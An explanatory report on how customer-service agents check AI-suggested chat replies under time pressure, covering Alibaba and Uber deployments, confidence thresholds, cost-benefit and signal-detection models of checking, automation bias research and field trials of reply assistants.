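# How call-centre agents check automated reply suggestions under time pressure

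## How suggested replies reach agents and what agents can do with them

A suggested reply is a message that software picks or writes for a customer-service worker, called an agent, during a conversation with a customer. The customer sees it only if the agent sends it. The agent can send it unchanged, edit it first, or ignore it and answer another way. Software companies sell the feature for live chat, email and phone calls, but researchers have studied it mainly in text chat.

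Companies that use suggested replies rely on agents to catch the software's mistakes. How well agents can do this depends partly on the software and partly on the job, which leaves them little time to check each suggestion.

### The working conditions

Two field experiments at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, studied agents who work entirely by text chat. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's shopping site Taobao receives about 400,000 requests a day for after-sales chats about returns, refunds, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees. A chatbot takes each customer first, and those it cannot help go on to a human agent, who in most cases works from home. The average chat lasted 466 seconds. For 181 of those seconds the agent was busy in another chat, because agents had an average of 2.68 chats open when a new one began. The number of chats an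 agent is handling at once is called the agent's concurrency. After 38% of chats, the customer came back within three days about the same issue, which Alibaba treats as a sign that the first chat did not settle it.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) covers the same platform in August 2024. Agents handled an average of 3.14 conversations at once, and the average gap between a customer's message and the reply was 14.76 seconds. In that time the agent has to read the message, find an answer and send it, often while watching other conversations. Checking a suggested reply has to fit into the same gap or lengthen it.

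Pay also discourages checking. Taobao's agents earned a base amount proportional to the number of chats they resolved in a shift, which Alibaba multiplied by a bonus coefficient for quality. Spending an extra minute on one chat left an agent less time to resolve others. A wrong answer reduced the agent's pay only if the quality measure picked up the error, and customers rated just 17% of chats. Targets for handle time (the total time an agent spends on one contact) discourage checking in much the same way, because they count the seconds spent on it against the agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists average handle time among a contact centre's critical metrics, alongside customer satisfaction and the share of issues that agents resolve at the first contact.

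Agents in such jobs relied on prepared material even before they received automated suggestions. Alibaba's standard procedures are decision trees that set out predefined responses and recommended actions for common problems. A sidebar next to the chat shows the customer's contact details, order history and earlier conversations above a library of prepared replies that the agent can search by keyword. A suggestion therefore often replaces a lookup, which was itself a kind of check because the agent had to decide what the problem was before typing a keyword.

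Conversations ran longer and dealt with harder problems for the 5,172 agents studied in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), who gave technical support by chat to customers of a large business-software firm. Firms outsource much of this work, many agents work overnight to match American business hours, and angry customers abuse them. *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025) describes an American meal-delivery company whose customers got in touch about late boxes, refunds and ingredients. Its agents covered chat, email and phone but received suggestions only in chat.

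### From a message to a prepared answer

The older way to produce a suggestion is to match the message to a prewritten answer. A model called a classifier assigns each message to one of a fixed set of categories, each of which has a prepared answer.

*COTA* (Molino, Zheng and Wang, 2018) describes an early large system that Uber built to suggest categories and replies for written support tickets. Before that, an agent who opened a ticket had to find its category in a seven-level tree with thousands of entries, then choose one of thousands of reply templates. With the new system, when a ticket arrived, the software collected the customer's text, the ticket's metadata (the time and product), and facts about the user and the trip. One model scored the possible categories and another scored the possible templates; a later version used a single model for both. When the agent opened the ticket,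 the system checked whether anything had changed and then displayed its top three suggestions. The agent picked one or went back to the tree.

An invented case shows what the scores do. A customer writes that she sent a pair of shoes back two weeks ago and still has no money. Three categories get most of the score:

| Category | Score | Prepared answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refund issued, bank still processing it | 0.62 | The money should arrive within five working days |
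| Return parcel not yet logged | 0.27 | Please send the tracking number |
| Refund went to another payment method | 0.11 | Here is where to find it |

If the warehouse never scanned her parcel, the second answer is the right one, but the agent can learn this only from the order record, not from her message. A system that always shows its ranking will then put the wrong answer at the top of the agent's list.

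Many systems therefore add a confidence threshold, a score below which they show nothing. At a threshold of 0.5, this customer's agent still sees the wrong answer first, while at 0.7 the agent sees no suggestion and searches the library as before. But if another customer writes the same words after the company has issued the refund, the higher threshold hides a correct answer. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of messages that get a suggestion. It also reduces the number of wrong suggestions, provided that high scores go with correct answers.

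Showing agents only high-scoring suggestions can remove most of the wrong ones, but it also withholds many correct ones. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, ran current classifiers on 762 synthetic customer requests, each with a known correct category. One classifier, JEV, was right 78.7% of the time overall and 97.1% of the time when its score was 0.9 or higher, with 14 errors remaining in that range. These figures imply that without a threshold, agents would get 762 suggestions, about 162 of them wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, they would get roughly 480, of which 14 would be wrong. They would get no suggestion for more than a third of the requests, including about 130 that JEV had classified correctly.

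Some errors survive even a high threshold. In 12 of JEV's 14 confident mistakes, the classifier assigned a category to a request that fitted none of those available. Eight of the nine specialised classifiers that Laskar and colleagues tested recognised only 6 to 27% of such requests. An agent handling an unusual problem can therefore be shown a confident but irrelevant answer. A threshold also doesn't carry over from one task to another. When the task was to label the outcome of a phone call from its transcript, four of the five best classifiers reached a score of 0.9 on only 14 to 28% of calls. The fifth reached it on 44%, but was right on only three-quarters of those.

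At Uber, the first template suggested by the better version of COTA was the one the agent had actually used on 55% of past tickets, and the top three included it on 75%. On about one ticket in four, therefore, none of the three suggestions matched. In a live test, Uber randomly assigned agents to work with the suggestions or with the old screen. Handle time fell by about 10% with suggestions, and customer satisfaction held steady or rose slightly. This is good evidence that the suggestions saved time, but weaker evidence about how well agents checked them, because neither measure counts the wrong templates that agents sent.

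Google's Smart Reply, which offered short answers to ordinary email, dates from the same period and set much of the pattern for later products. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, restricted it to a vetted set of responses so that it could never produce a rude or garbled one. A separate model first estimated whether the user was likely to answer the email from a phone. According to *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), only emails that scored above a threshold got suggestions, typically three short ones. About 11% of messages passed. The threshold tested whether a reply was wanted, not whether the suggested reply was correct. Kannan and colleagues thought it might be worth setting it a little low, because an unused suggestion does almost no harm. That is sensible for personal email, but in customer service the greater harm comes from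 a wrong suggestion that an agent uses.

### When the software writes the reply

Fixed lists of replies are still in use. Google Cloud's *Smart Reply*, a product for support chat, learns from at least 30,000 of a company's own conversations and builds a list of permitted messages. Agents see only suggestions from that list. Zendesk, which makes help-desk software, offers agents prepared answers that colleagues used on similar tickets in the past nine months. But the market is moving towards generated text. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Assist release notes*, during 2025 the company withdrew tools that completed agents' sentences and tools that pointed agents to stored articles and frequently asked questions, and referred customers to replacements that generate text.

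The replacements use large language models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that such a model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word from the words before it, and that its makers then adjust it, for instance by having people rank its answers. The model can write a grammatical reply to any message, including one that no category covers, but the reply can be factually wrong.

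This changes the kind of mistake an agent has to catch. When a classifier fails, it usually suggests an answer to the wrong problem, in sentences that someone at the company approved beforehand, and a glance at the customer's message may be enough to spot the mistake. For the customer with the missing refund, a language model with access to her order might draft: "I'm sorry about the wait, Maria. We issued your refund of £48.50 on 3 March, and it should reach your Visa card by Friday." This draft addresses the right problem and sounds kind, but the amount, the date, the card or the promised day could each be wrong, and the agent couldn't tell from the wording.

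Companies try to limit this by tying drafts to documents. NiCE's *Copilot for Agents* bases some suggestions on the company's own knowledge base, and the email tool from ServiceNow (2025) uses the case, the earlier messages and excerpts from help articles that the agent selects. A document still has to be chosen, though, and the classifier's earlier weakness recurs at this step. Laskar and colleagues gave models a conversation and three articles and asked which article, if any, answered the customer's question. When none did, JEV and two other leading classifiers correctly indicated this in only 26 to 49% of cases. The best general-purpose language model in the comparison did so in 77%, but still missed almost a quarter. If a model then drafts a reply from an irrelevant article, the reply can read smoothly despite the error.

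Some assistants now do more than suggest replies. AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) describes software that handles a product return by pulling up the order history, calculating the refund and starting the return process. An agent who checks that work has to verify the refund amount and the return itself, as well as the wording of the reply.

### How a suggestion appears on screen

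The simplest arrangement keeps suggestions separate from the box where the agent types. At Alibaba, a language model wrote a one-line diagnosis of the problem and a one-line solution in a separate message box. The agent could send either line with one click, copy it into the chat box and rewrite it, or ignore it. Salesforce's *See how reply recommendations work* shows a similar panel that lists several replies, each with a button to post it and a button to edit it. The list refreshes after every customer message. With a panel, the agent's reply box stays empty, and no suggestion is sent unless the agent acts. However, posting a suggestion takes one click, while editing it takes a click and some typing.

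Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets* describes a draft that fills the reply box, with a button to approve it. The agent can click into the text to change it or click a cross to remove it. An agent who has already started typing sees a banner above the box instead. A new suggestion follows each customer message, but suggestions stop for the rest of the conversation once the agent has dismissed three. Having to clear a draft before writing their own reply probably nudges agents towards approval, though they are also more likely to read a draft directly in front of them than one in a box at the edge of the screen.

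When suggestions come as a ranked list, the agent also has to choose among them. Of the Smart Reply suggestions that email users chose, 45% came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third. These counts don't show whether the ranking was good or people favoured whatever came first. Some products show the model's confidence beside each suggestion. NiCE's *Google Contact Center AI*, for example, scores every suggestion from 1 to 100. Such a score could help an agent decide which suggestions to check more carefully, as long as the agent remembers that high-confidence errors are concentrated in unusual cases.

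Source links are the feature most directly relevant to checking. In Zendesk's product, an agent who hovers over an icon sees why the software made the suggestion and, with the right permission, which procedure, help article or solved ticket it came from. The agent can then click to open the source. The display omits other kinds of source and appears only when the agent hovers over the icon. Agents also cannot preview attachments to prepared answers, which go to the customer when the agent approves the answer.

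On phone calls, agents speak their replies instead of sending them. *Amazon Connect now supports AI agent assistance and summarization for Agentforce Service* (AWS, 2025) describes a live transcript of the call with recommendations beside it. In its example, a customer asks to update a payment method, and a recommended response and a step-by-step guide appear while the agent is still talking to her. The agent has to listen, read and speak more or less at once, and the customer can hear any pause. Agents can read the suggestion aloud word for word, paraphrase it or leave out part of it. None of these choices involves a click, so phone systems have no simple record of acceptance like the one in chat, which may be one reason so little of the research covers calls.

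### What an agent has to check

The draft to Maria makes claims of different kinds, and the evidence for each sits in a different place.

| Part of the reply | Where the agent has to look | How the draft could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's intent | Her messages, including the earlier ones | She wants a replacement pair, not the money |
| Account facts | Order history, payment record, past contacts | The warehouse never logged the parcel, so nobody has issued a refund |
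| Company policy | The standard procedure or help article | Card refunds take ten working days, not five |
| Tone | The draft, read against her mood | This is her third contact, and a breezy apology will grate |

An agent can judge only the tone from the draft and the last message alone. To check intent, the agent may need to scroll up through the conversation. Account facts have to be checked in the customer panel, and policy in the library or through a source link. The policy must also be the version that applies to this customer. Molino and colleagues note that at Uber the correct policy, and so the correct template, could depend on the user's country. A source link helps the agent check policy, such as how long refunds take, but is almost no help with account facts, such as whether this customer's refund was issued.

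An agent can read a whole suggestion attentively without verifying it. Reading catches clumsy phrasing and off-topic answers, which language models have made rarer. To catch the remaining faults, the agent has to look elsewhere on the screen, which takes up more of the fifteen seconds.

### Accepting, editing and overriding

An agent accepts a suggestion by sending it, either unchanged (which Ni and colleagues call complete adherence) or after editing (partial adherence). An agent overrides a suggestion by ignoring it and writing or picking a different reply. Either choice can be good or bad, depending on whether the suggestion was right. Accepting wrong suggestions is over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is under-reliance. A wrong suggestion that reaches the customer is an escaped error.

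Discrimination measures how well an agent tells right suggestions from wrong ones. It equals *r* − *w*, where *r* is the share of right suggestions that the agent accepts and *w* is the share of wrong suggestions that the agent accepts. An agent who accepts every right suggestion and no wrong one scores 1, and an agent who pays no attention to correctness scores 0.

Companies find it much easier to count acceptance, and an acceptance rate cannot stand in for discrimination. If a share *q* of all suggestions is right, then

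acceptance rate = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *w*

and many combinations of *r* and *w* give the same total. Imagine two agents who each receive 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and who never edit. The first looks things up, and accepts 76 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. The second clicks through four out of every five without reading, and accepts 64 right and 16 wrong. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%. The first has a discrimination of 0.75 and lets 4 errors escape; the second has a discrimination of zero and lets 16 escape.

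The acceptance rate can also change while the agent's care stays the same. If the software improves until 95 suggestions in 100 are right, the first agent, checking exactly as before, will accept about 91% of all suggestions. A manager might wrongly attribute the rise to growing carelessness or growing trust.

Edits also don't reliably show whether an agent checked a suggested reply. An agent may change the greeting but leave a wrong refund date in place. An agent who opens the order record, finds every detail correct and sends the draft unchanged looks the same in a log of clicks as one who never read it. A wrong draft that the agent corrects before sending still counts as an acceptance, although the error never reaches the customer. An unused suggestion leaves the same record whether the agent considered and rejected it or never looked at it. To tell these cases apart, someone has to establish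 separately which suggestions were right.

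## Theory: when checking is worth the time

An agent who checks suggested replies spends time on every one of them, and gets nothing for it when the suggestion was right all along. Checking pays only if the errors it catches are worth more than the time it takes. Let *e* be the share of suggestions that are wrong, *f* the chance that a check finds an error, *L* the loss when an error reaches the customer, and *t* the cost of the time one check takes. Then checking pays when

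*e* × *f* × *L* > *t*

Few agents would calculate whether a check is worth the time, but people do seem to respond to both the effort and the benefit of checking. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) reports that, in experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations stopped people from accepting wrong suggestions only if they made checking easier or more worthwhile.

### A worked example

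The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 5% of suggestions are wrong, that a check finds 60% of the errors, and that each missed error costs the firm £10 in repeat contacts and lost goodwill. A check takes 45 seconds, about three times the average gap between message and reply at Alibaba, and the agent's time costs £15 an hour. Each check then saves the firm an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × £10 = £0.30 and uses £0.19 of the agent's time, so the firm should want its agents to check.

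If the software improves until only 1% of suggestions are wrong, a check saves £0.06 on average but still costs £0.19, so it no longer pays, even for the firm. If the firm sends 100,000 replies a day, 1,000 of them contain an error. Checking every reply would take 1,250 hours and cost £18,750, but it would catch 600 errors and save only £6,000, so on these figures the firm is right to let all 1,000 wrong answers reach customers.

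Checking is worth its cost only when more than about 3.1% of suggested replies are wrong, so more accurate software can leave customers with more wrong answers. With 5% wrong and every reply checked, 2,000 errors a day reach customers. When the error rate falls to 3%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so all 3,000 errors reach them. The firm is still better off, because its daily cost (errors plus checking time) falls from £38,750 to £30,000.

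When 1% of suggestions are wrong, rare but very costly errors can make checking worth the time again by raising the average loss above £31.25. Suppose 98 errors in 100 cost £10 and the other two cost £2,000 each, perhaps because the reply promises a large refund that the firm then has to honour. The average loss is now £49.80 and a check is worth £0.30. This assumes that checks find the £2,000 errors as often as the £10 ones, but checking would still be worthwhile if they found only about a third of the £2,000 errors. Agents see such errors too rarely to learn from them. They occur once in 5,000 replies, so an agent who sends 100 replies a day would meet one about every ten working weeks.

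The value of checking also varies between suggestions, which an average does not show. Laskar and colleagues' results for the classifier JEV imply that about 3% of its high-scoring suggestions were wrong, against more than half of the rest. With the costs above, checking a low-scoring suggestion would be worth about £3.15, and checking a high-scoring one would be worth slightly less than the time it took. Such a firm would do better to direct its agents' checking towards low-scoring suggestions than to ask them to check all suggestions more or less often.

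### Who bears the loss

The firm's sums are not the agent's. Suppose an agent bears only £0.50 of each £10 loss, through a slightly lower quality bonus. The customer may lose something too, such as an afternoon spent chasing a refund, which the firm never pays for. If that is worth £25, the same check has three different values, all to be set against £0.19 of time:

| Whose losses count | Loss per error | Value of a check, 5% wrong | Value of a check, 1% wrong |
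|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | £0.50 | £0.015 | £0.003 |
| The firm's | £10 | £0.30 | £0.06 |
| The firm's and the customer's | £35 | £1.05 | £0.21 |

When 5% of suggestions are wrong, the firm wants agents to check them, but an agent has almost no reason to do so. At 1%, the firm no longer wants the check either, although checking would still produce a net gain for the firm and customer combined.

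How strongly an agent resists checking depends on who pays for the time it takes. Agents paid per chat, as at Taobao, bear that cost themselves. With the invented figures and a 5% error rate, such an agent would have to bear £6.25 of every £10 loss to break even on a check. Under an hourly wage, the firm pays for the time, leaving aside handle-time targets.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a formal model of the conflict between a worker's interests and the institution's. The worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to software without checking the result, or delegate it and check. The worker chooses the option that is best for them, while the institution cares more about success and less about the worker's effort. A worker who is poor at finding errors gains little from checking and may rationally skip it, which leaves the institution worse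 off. This can happen even though no one in the model is lazy or mistaken about how good the software is.

In the model, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work handed over, so the best share is either none or all. A small difference in ability can therefore switch a worker from one to the other, and so can better software. When the software improves, a fast worker who is bad at spotting errors may give up careful manual work for unchecked suggestions, which lowers quality.

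Huang and colleagues use one clinician's chest X-ray readings to show how real data could fit the model. Working alone, the clinician fully matched the experts' diagnosis in 17 of 38 cases. With the software's help, the clinician did so in 15 of 38 and took about a third less time. A difference of two cases is not evidence of harm, and they offer the example only as an illustration.

### How long to check

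The worked example treats checking as all or nothing, but an agent might instead glance at the order record for ten seconds. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) borrows a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects, in which each extra minute of looking is less likely to turn something up than the one before. The best plan is to stop when another second of checking is expected to save less than a second. Below a certain error rate, checking is not worthwhile at all. That threshold is the average time it takes to find an existing error, divided by the time saved by catching it, which is the time lost to an escaped error minus the time a repair takes.

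In the invented example, a check that finds 60% of errors in 45 seconds implies an average finding time of about 49 seconds. An escaped error costs £10, or 40 minutes of paid time. If repairs take almost no time, the threshold is about 2%, and the best policy looks like this:

| Suggestions that are wrong | Best checking time | Replies that still go out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 seconds | 2% |
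| 5% | 44 seconds | 2% |
| 3% | 19 seconds | 2% |
| 1% | None | 1% |

As the software's error rate falls from 10% to 3%, agents get faster, but the replies customers receive are no more accurate. Accuracy improves only once the error rate falls below the threshold at which checking is worth the time. Making checks quicker does more for accuracy. Halving the average time it takes to find an error, for example by putting the refund record next to the draft, also halves the threshold, from 2% to 1%.

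In this version, errors stay at 2% of replies as the software improves, whereas in the all-or-nothing version they rose from 2% to 3%. Which version is more realistic depends on whether agents can do a 19-second check. That may not be possible if they must open another screen and find the right order before learning anything. Lijo tested the theory on a language model that reviewed another model's drafts. The reviewer's checking switched on and off near the break-even point, with little in between, but this is only a hint about how people behave. The steady 2% also depends on the formula used for how quickly checks find errors. With other formulas, the error rate drifts as the software improves.

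The policy assumes that the agent knows the error rate. Suppose the true rate is 5% but the agent believes it is 2.5%. The agent then checks for 10 seconds instead of 44, and the share of replies that go out wrong doubles to 4%. This saves 34 seconds per reply, but the extra errors outweigh the saving and leave the firm with a net loss equivalent to 15 seconds per reply. If the agent instead believes the rate is 10%, the net loss is only about 9 seconds. Overestimating the error rate is therefore the less harmful mistake, but it is the one that will show up in a handle-time report, because the agent spends longer checking.

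Agents can't easily find out the true error rate. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation study, assumes that people learn the truth about a system only when they verify its answers, while unchecked use gives them a noisier and more favourable impression. This is plausible in customer service, where a customer given the wrong refund date may come back a week later and reach a different agent. Even an agent who checks thoroughly needs a long run of correct suggestions. By Lijo's formula, an agent in the example would have to check about 145 in a row and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was below the 2% threshold.

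### Seeing the error, and being willing to act on it

So far the chance of finding an error has been a single number, *f*. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, uses two numbers instead. Here the signal is a wrong suggestion. The hit rate is the share of wrong suggestions the agent stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right suggestions the agent stops. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate equals the discrimination score *r* − *w*.

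The theory supposes that each suggestion leaves the agent with some degree of suspicion. Wrong suggestions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how suspicious a suggestion must look before the agent stops it. Both come from the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

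*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A *d′* of zero means that the agent cannot tell right from wrong at all, and a higher *c* means that the agent is readier to accept.

Time pressure could change either *d′* or *c*. An agent with no time to open the order record has less evidence, which lowers *d′*. Stopping a suggestion also takes time, because the agent must usually write something else. A hurried agent may therefore let doubtful suggestions through, which raises *c*. The table shows how each change would affect a hypothetical agent who sees 80 right and 20 wrong suggestions and never edits them.

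| Condition | *d′* | *c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Suggestions sent | Wrong ones sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 2.5 | 0.4 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 4 |
| Readier to accept | 2.5 | 0.9 | 63% | 2% | 86 | 7 |
| Less able to tell | 1.2 | 0.4 | 58% | 16% | 76 | 8 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.9 | 38% | 7% | 87 | 12 |

The agent who is readier to accept suggestions and the one who is less able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones send almost the same number of wrong replies, but the acceptance rate rises for the first and falls for the second. The usual definitions of over-reliance do not help much here. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including accepting more suggestions than the system gets right and accepting wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The system in the table is right 80% of the time, so neither definition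 counts the agent who sends 76 suggestions as over-reliant, even though that agent sends twice as many wrong replies as before.

The two effects also call for different remedies. If pressure makes agents more willing to accept suggestions, a firm can change what it rewards. If pressure leaves agents unable to see the errors, a stronger incentive to catch them will make agents reject more suggestions, including correct ones, unless it also gets them to look at the record. Laboratory experiments can separate the two effects because the experimenter knows which suggestions were wrong.

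A high criterion can be reasonable when errors are rare, because most suggestions that look suspicious are then right. At a 5% error rate there are 19 right suggestions for every wrong one, and at 1% there are 99. An agent who wants to limit the combined harm from missed errors and needless stops should therefore require evidence about five times as strong before stopping a suggestion at the 1% rate.

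### When people mean to check and still miss errors

Deciding to skip a check can be sensible, but psychologists have also described unintentional failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on two of them, complacency and automation bias.

Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system. It occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the system for attention. An agent with three chats open, typing to one customer while a suggestion waits in another chat, closely fits this description. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

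Automation bias leads people who make decisions with an imperfect aid to commit two kinds of error. They make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the aid did not prompt them. In the case of Maria's missing refund, it would be an error of commission to send a draft with the wrong date, and an error of omission to never raise the unlogged parcel because the draft did not mention it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, that it affects teams as well as individuals, and that attention is central to both automation bias and complacency.

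People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, both in laboratory searches and in jobs such as screening luggage for weapons. This is partly because rarity justifies a stricter criterion for deciding that something is a target, and partly because people give up the search sooner after a long run of finding nothing. In the cost-benefit rule, *f* may therefore fall along with *e*. If the check in the worked example found only 40% of errors once they had become rare, it would be worth £0.04 instead of £0.06.

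In all of these cases the agent may fully intend to check, and may even have the order record open. What a firm should do depends on why the check doesn't happen. An agent who skips checks because they aren't worth the time will check more if errors have worse consequences for the agent or if checks are quicker or easier. An agent whose attention is on another chat may want to do better and still fail, so fewer chats would help more.

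Researchers do not always distinguish between failing to check because attention lapses and deciding that checking is not worth the time. In *When humans stop thinking* (2026), Le and Kunz define AI complacency in service work as a tendency to "intentionally neglect" checking the software's output. They cite Parasuraman and Manzey, but intentional neglect is much closer to a cost-benefit decision than to a lapse of attention. Their remedy, holding employees accountable for monitoring, also fits a cost-benefit decision.

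### Falling asleep at the wheel

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives the best-known argument that better software can make people worse at checking. In his model, a recruiter sees a system's prediction about a job candidate and can either follow it or put in a fixed amount of effort to find the right answer with certainty. The recruiter follows the prediction whenever the remaining chance of error is too small to justify the effort. The recruiter is always right at both extremes, making the effort every time with a useless system and never with a perfect one. In between, the recruiter follows some wrong predictions, so accuracy first falls and then rises as the system improves.

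In the model, each skipped check is a sound decision for the recruiter, not a lapse in attention as the title suggests. Accuracy dips because effort is all or nothing, which also explains the jump from 2,000 to 3,000 errors in the worked example. The model also assumes that effort always succeeds, so it overstates how well people do with a bad system.

To test the idea, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and gave each of them 44 job applications. They chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured that ability, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no system or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and he told them how accurate theirs was. They practised on 12 applications with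 feedback, then judged 32 without it. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% system spent 9 or 10 seconds longer on each application than those without a system, who spent about 20 seconds. Those with the 85% system also spent about 20 seconds. Recruiters followed the better system's advice 74% of the time and the weaker system's 53% of the time. This fits the claim that people look less closely when they believe the software is good, although the number of clicks to open parts of an application hardly differed.

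The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the shares of correct decisions from the published results:

| System | Correct on its own | Recruiters' decisions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% |
| Better | 85% | 74% |

The one-point gap between the two groups with imperfect systems could easily be due to chance (the *p*-value was about 0.5). A gap favouring the weaker system appeared only on a ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence, where it was borderline statistically significant. Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance.

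Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson from these numbers. If the recruiters with the better system had always followed it, they would have been right 85% of the time. Overriding it lowered their accuracy by 11 points, so if anything they were too vigilant. He also points out that the descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as percentage. The better system was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" and made "some". Any of those words could have changed how carefully people worked. He expects a repeat of the experiment to find the same effect on time but no effect on accuracy.

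The study seems to be decent evidence that people spend less time checking software they have been told is good, but poor evidence that their final decisions get worse. Applying it to customer service takes care. Unlike agents, the recruiters had no queue, and they earned a bonus for being right, while agents often have little to gain from accuracy. But an agent can open the order record and see for certain whether the company issued a refund. The recruiters had no such record of a candidate's mathematical ability, so their overrides were more likely to do harm than an agent's.

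### Two predictions for busy periods

When chats pile up, every second an agent spends on one customer keeps another waiting, so the agent's time becomes more valuable. In the worked example with 5% of suggestions wrong, checking pays the firm as long as that time is worth less than £24 an hour. A long enough queue could raise its value above £24. Agents should then accept more suggestions, decide faster and let more errors through. On a phone call, the value of the agent's time could rise sooner, because the customer hears the silence during a check.

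Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model in which workers have a fixed amount of time. When time is short, some workers who would otherwise have written the reply themselves no longer have time to do so. Those who are also poor at finding errors gain little from checking, so they accept the suggestion unchecked. Under the conditions where this happens in the model, quality falls.

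But accepting a suggestion also takes time, because the agent must at least read it. Lijo notes that the time people spend instructing the software, waiting for it and checking its work limits how much it can speed them up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reading a suggestion takes 8 seconds. The suggestion can save a lot of time on an unfamiliar problem that would take a minute to answer by hand. But if the agent can paste a stock answer to a routine question in 5 seconds, using the suggestion is slower, even if the agent sends it unchecked. A busy agent would do well to stop looking at the panel. The rival prediction is therefore that agents use suggestions less when they are busy, especially quick and experienced agents with routine messages. In Huang and colleagues' model, too, workers who are faster on their own hand over less to the software.

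The two accounts predict different changes in the acceptance rates recorded in activity logs as agents handle more conversations at once. Agents will accept a larger share of the suggestions they are shown if the time needed to check them matters most, and a smaller share if the time needed to read them does. Both effects could occur together, with new agents accepting suggestions without checking them and experienced agents typing replies from memory. The average acceptance rate might then barely change while new agents missed more errors. Acceptance is also more likely to rise on screens where a draft fills the reply box than on those where suggestions appear in a side panel.

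## Field trials: effects on speed, ratings and repeat contacts

Three studies in working support centres have measured whether reply suggestions make customer service faster and better. All three cover text chat, so they offer no direct evidence about phone calls. They also measure the combined effect of how good the suggestions were and how carefully agents used them.

### The three support centres

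Alibaba's experiment, which Ni and colleagues analysed, has the strongest design. The company took 5,940 Taobao agents with less than a year in the job and randomly gave 2,895 of them access to a new assistant for four weeks, from 23 January to 19 February 2024. The other 3,045 kept their old tools. The assistant suggested diagnoses and solutions, and ran on Alibaba's own Qwen language models. The data cover the trial and the four weeks before it, with about 2.56 million chats in total. Before the trial, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 24 measures, so a later gap is probably due to the assistant. Alibaba gave the assistant to every agent the day after the trial ended, which rules out a longer comparison.

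The business-software firm in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues introduced an older tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, in stages, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Of the 5,172 agents, 1,636 eventually had access, each after attending a three-hour online session. Only two people ran these sessions and the firm had bought a limited number of licences, so managers decided who went when. This made the comparison weaker than random assignment would have. The agents they chose were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, against 1.7 for agents who never got the tool. The researchers therefore compared the change in each agent's results after access with the change among agents without access over the same months. A small pilot in August 2020 did assign access at random. The researchers could identify only the 22 agents who received the tool, so they compared them with other colleagues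 and found similar effects on speed.

*Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) covers 138 agents and about 257,000 conversations at a subscription company from December 2020 to November 2021. The company is probably the meal-delivery business where Zhang and Narayandas also studied agents' moods. It switched the assistant on for different agents on different dates and told each agent only the day before. The supplier did not update the model during the study, so updates cannot explain any change in the assistant's effect.

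Zhang and Narayandas tested whether five agent characteristics predicted when agents got access, and none did so significantly. The test is weak because there were so few agents. Agents who worked only in chat got access about 29 days earlier than those who also covered other channels, a difference that could be real or due to chance.

Two of the three tools are about five years old, and the third is nearly three. Current models are far more capable, so the time savings in these trials may be a poor guide to what companies can expect today. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* describes a different arrangement that Alibaba has since tested, in which software conducts the chat and a human steps in when needed.

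### Having the assistant and using it

Alibaba's agents with access to the assistant sent a suggestion, edited or not, in roughly a quarter of their chats. The effect of access is the difference between all agents who had the assistant and all who did not, regardless of how much they used it. A manager would want to know this effect before installing the software and letting agents decide whether to use it.

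The effect of use is harder to measure. Comparing the chats in which agents used a suggestion with the chats in which they didn't would mislead, because agents chose when to use one and the lower-rated agents chose to do so more often. Ni and colleagues got round this by using the random assignment. Access raised the share of chats with a suggestion from zero to about 23% on days with a rated chat, and raised the average rating by 0.042 points. If access matters only because agents use suggestions, the whole gain must come from those 23% of chats, which makes the effect of use

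0.042 ÷ 0.228 ≈ 0.184 points

The same calculation gives the other figures for use:

| Outcome at Alibaba | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Chat duration | −1.1% | −4.1% |
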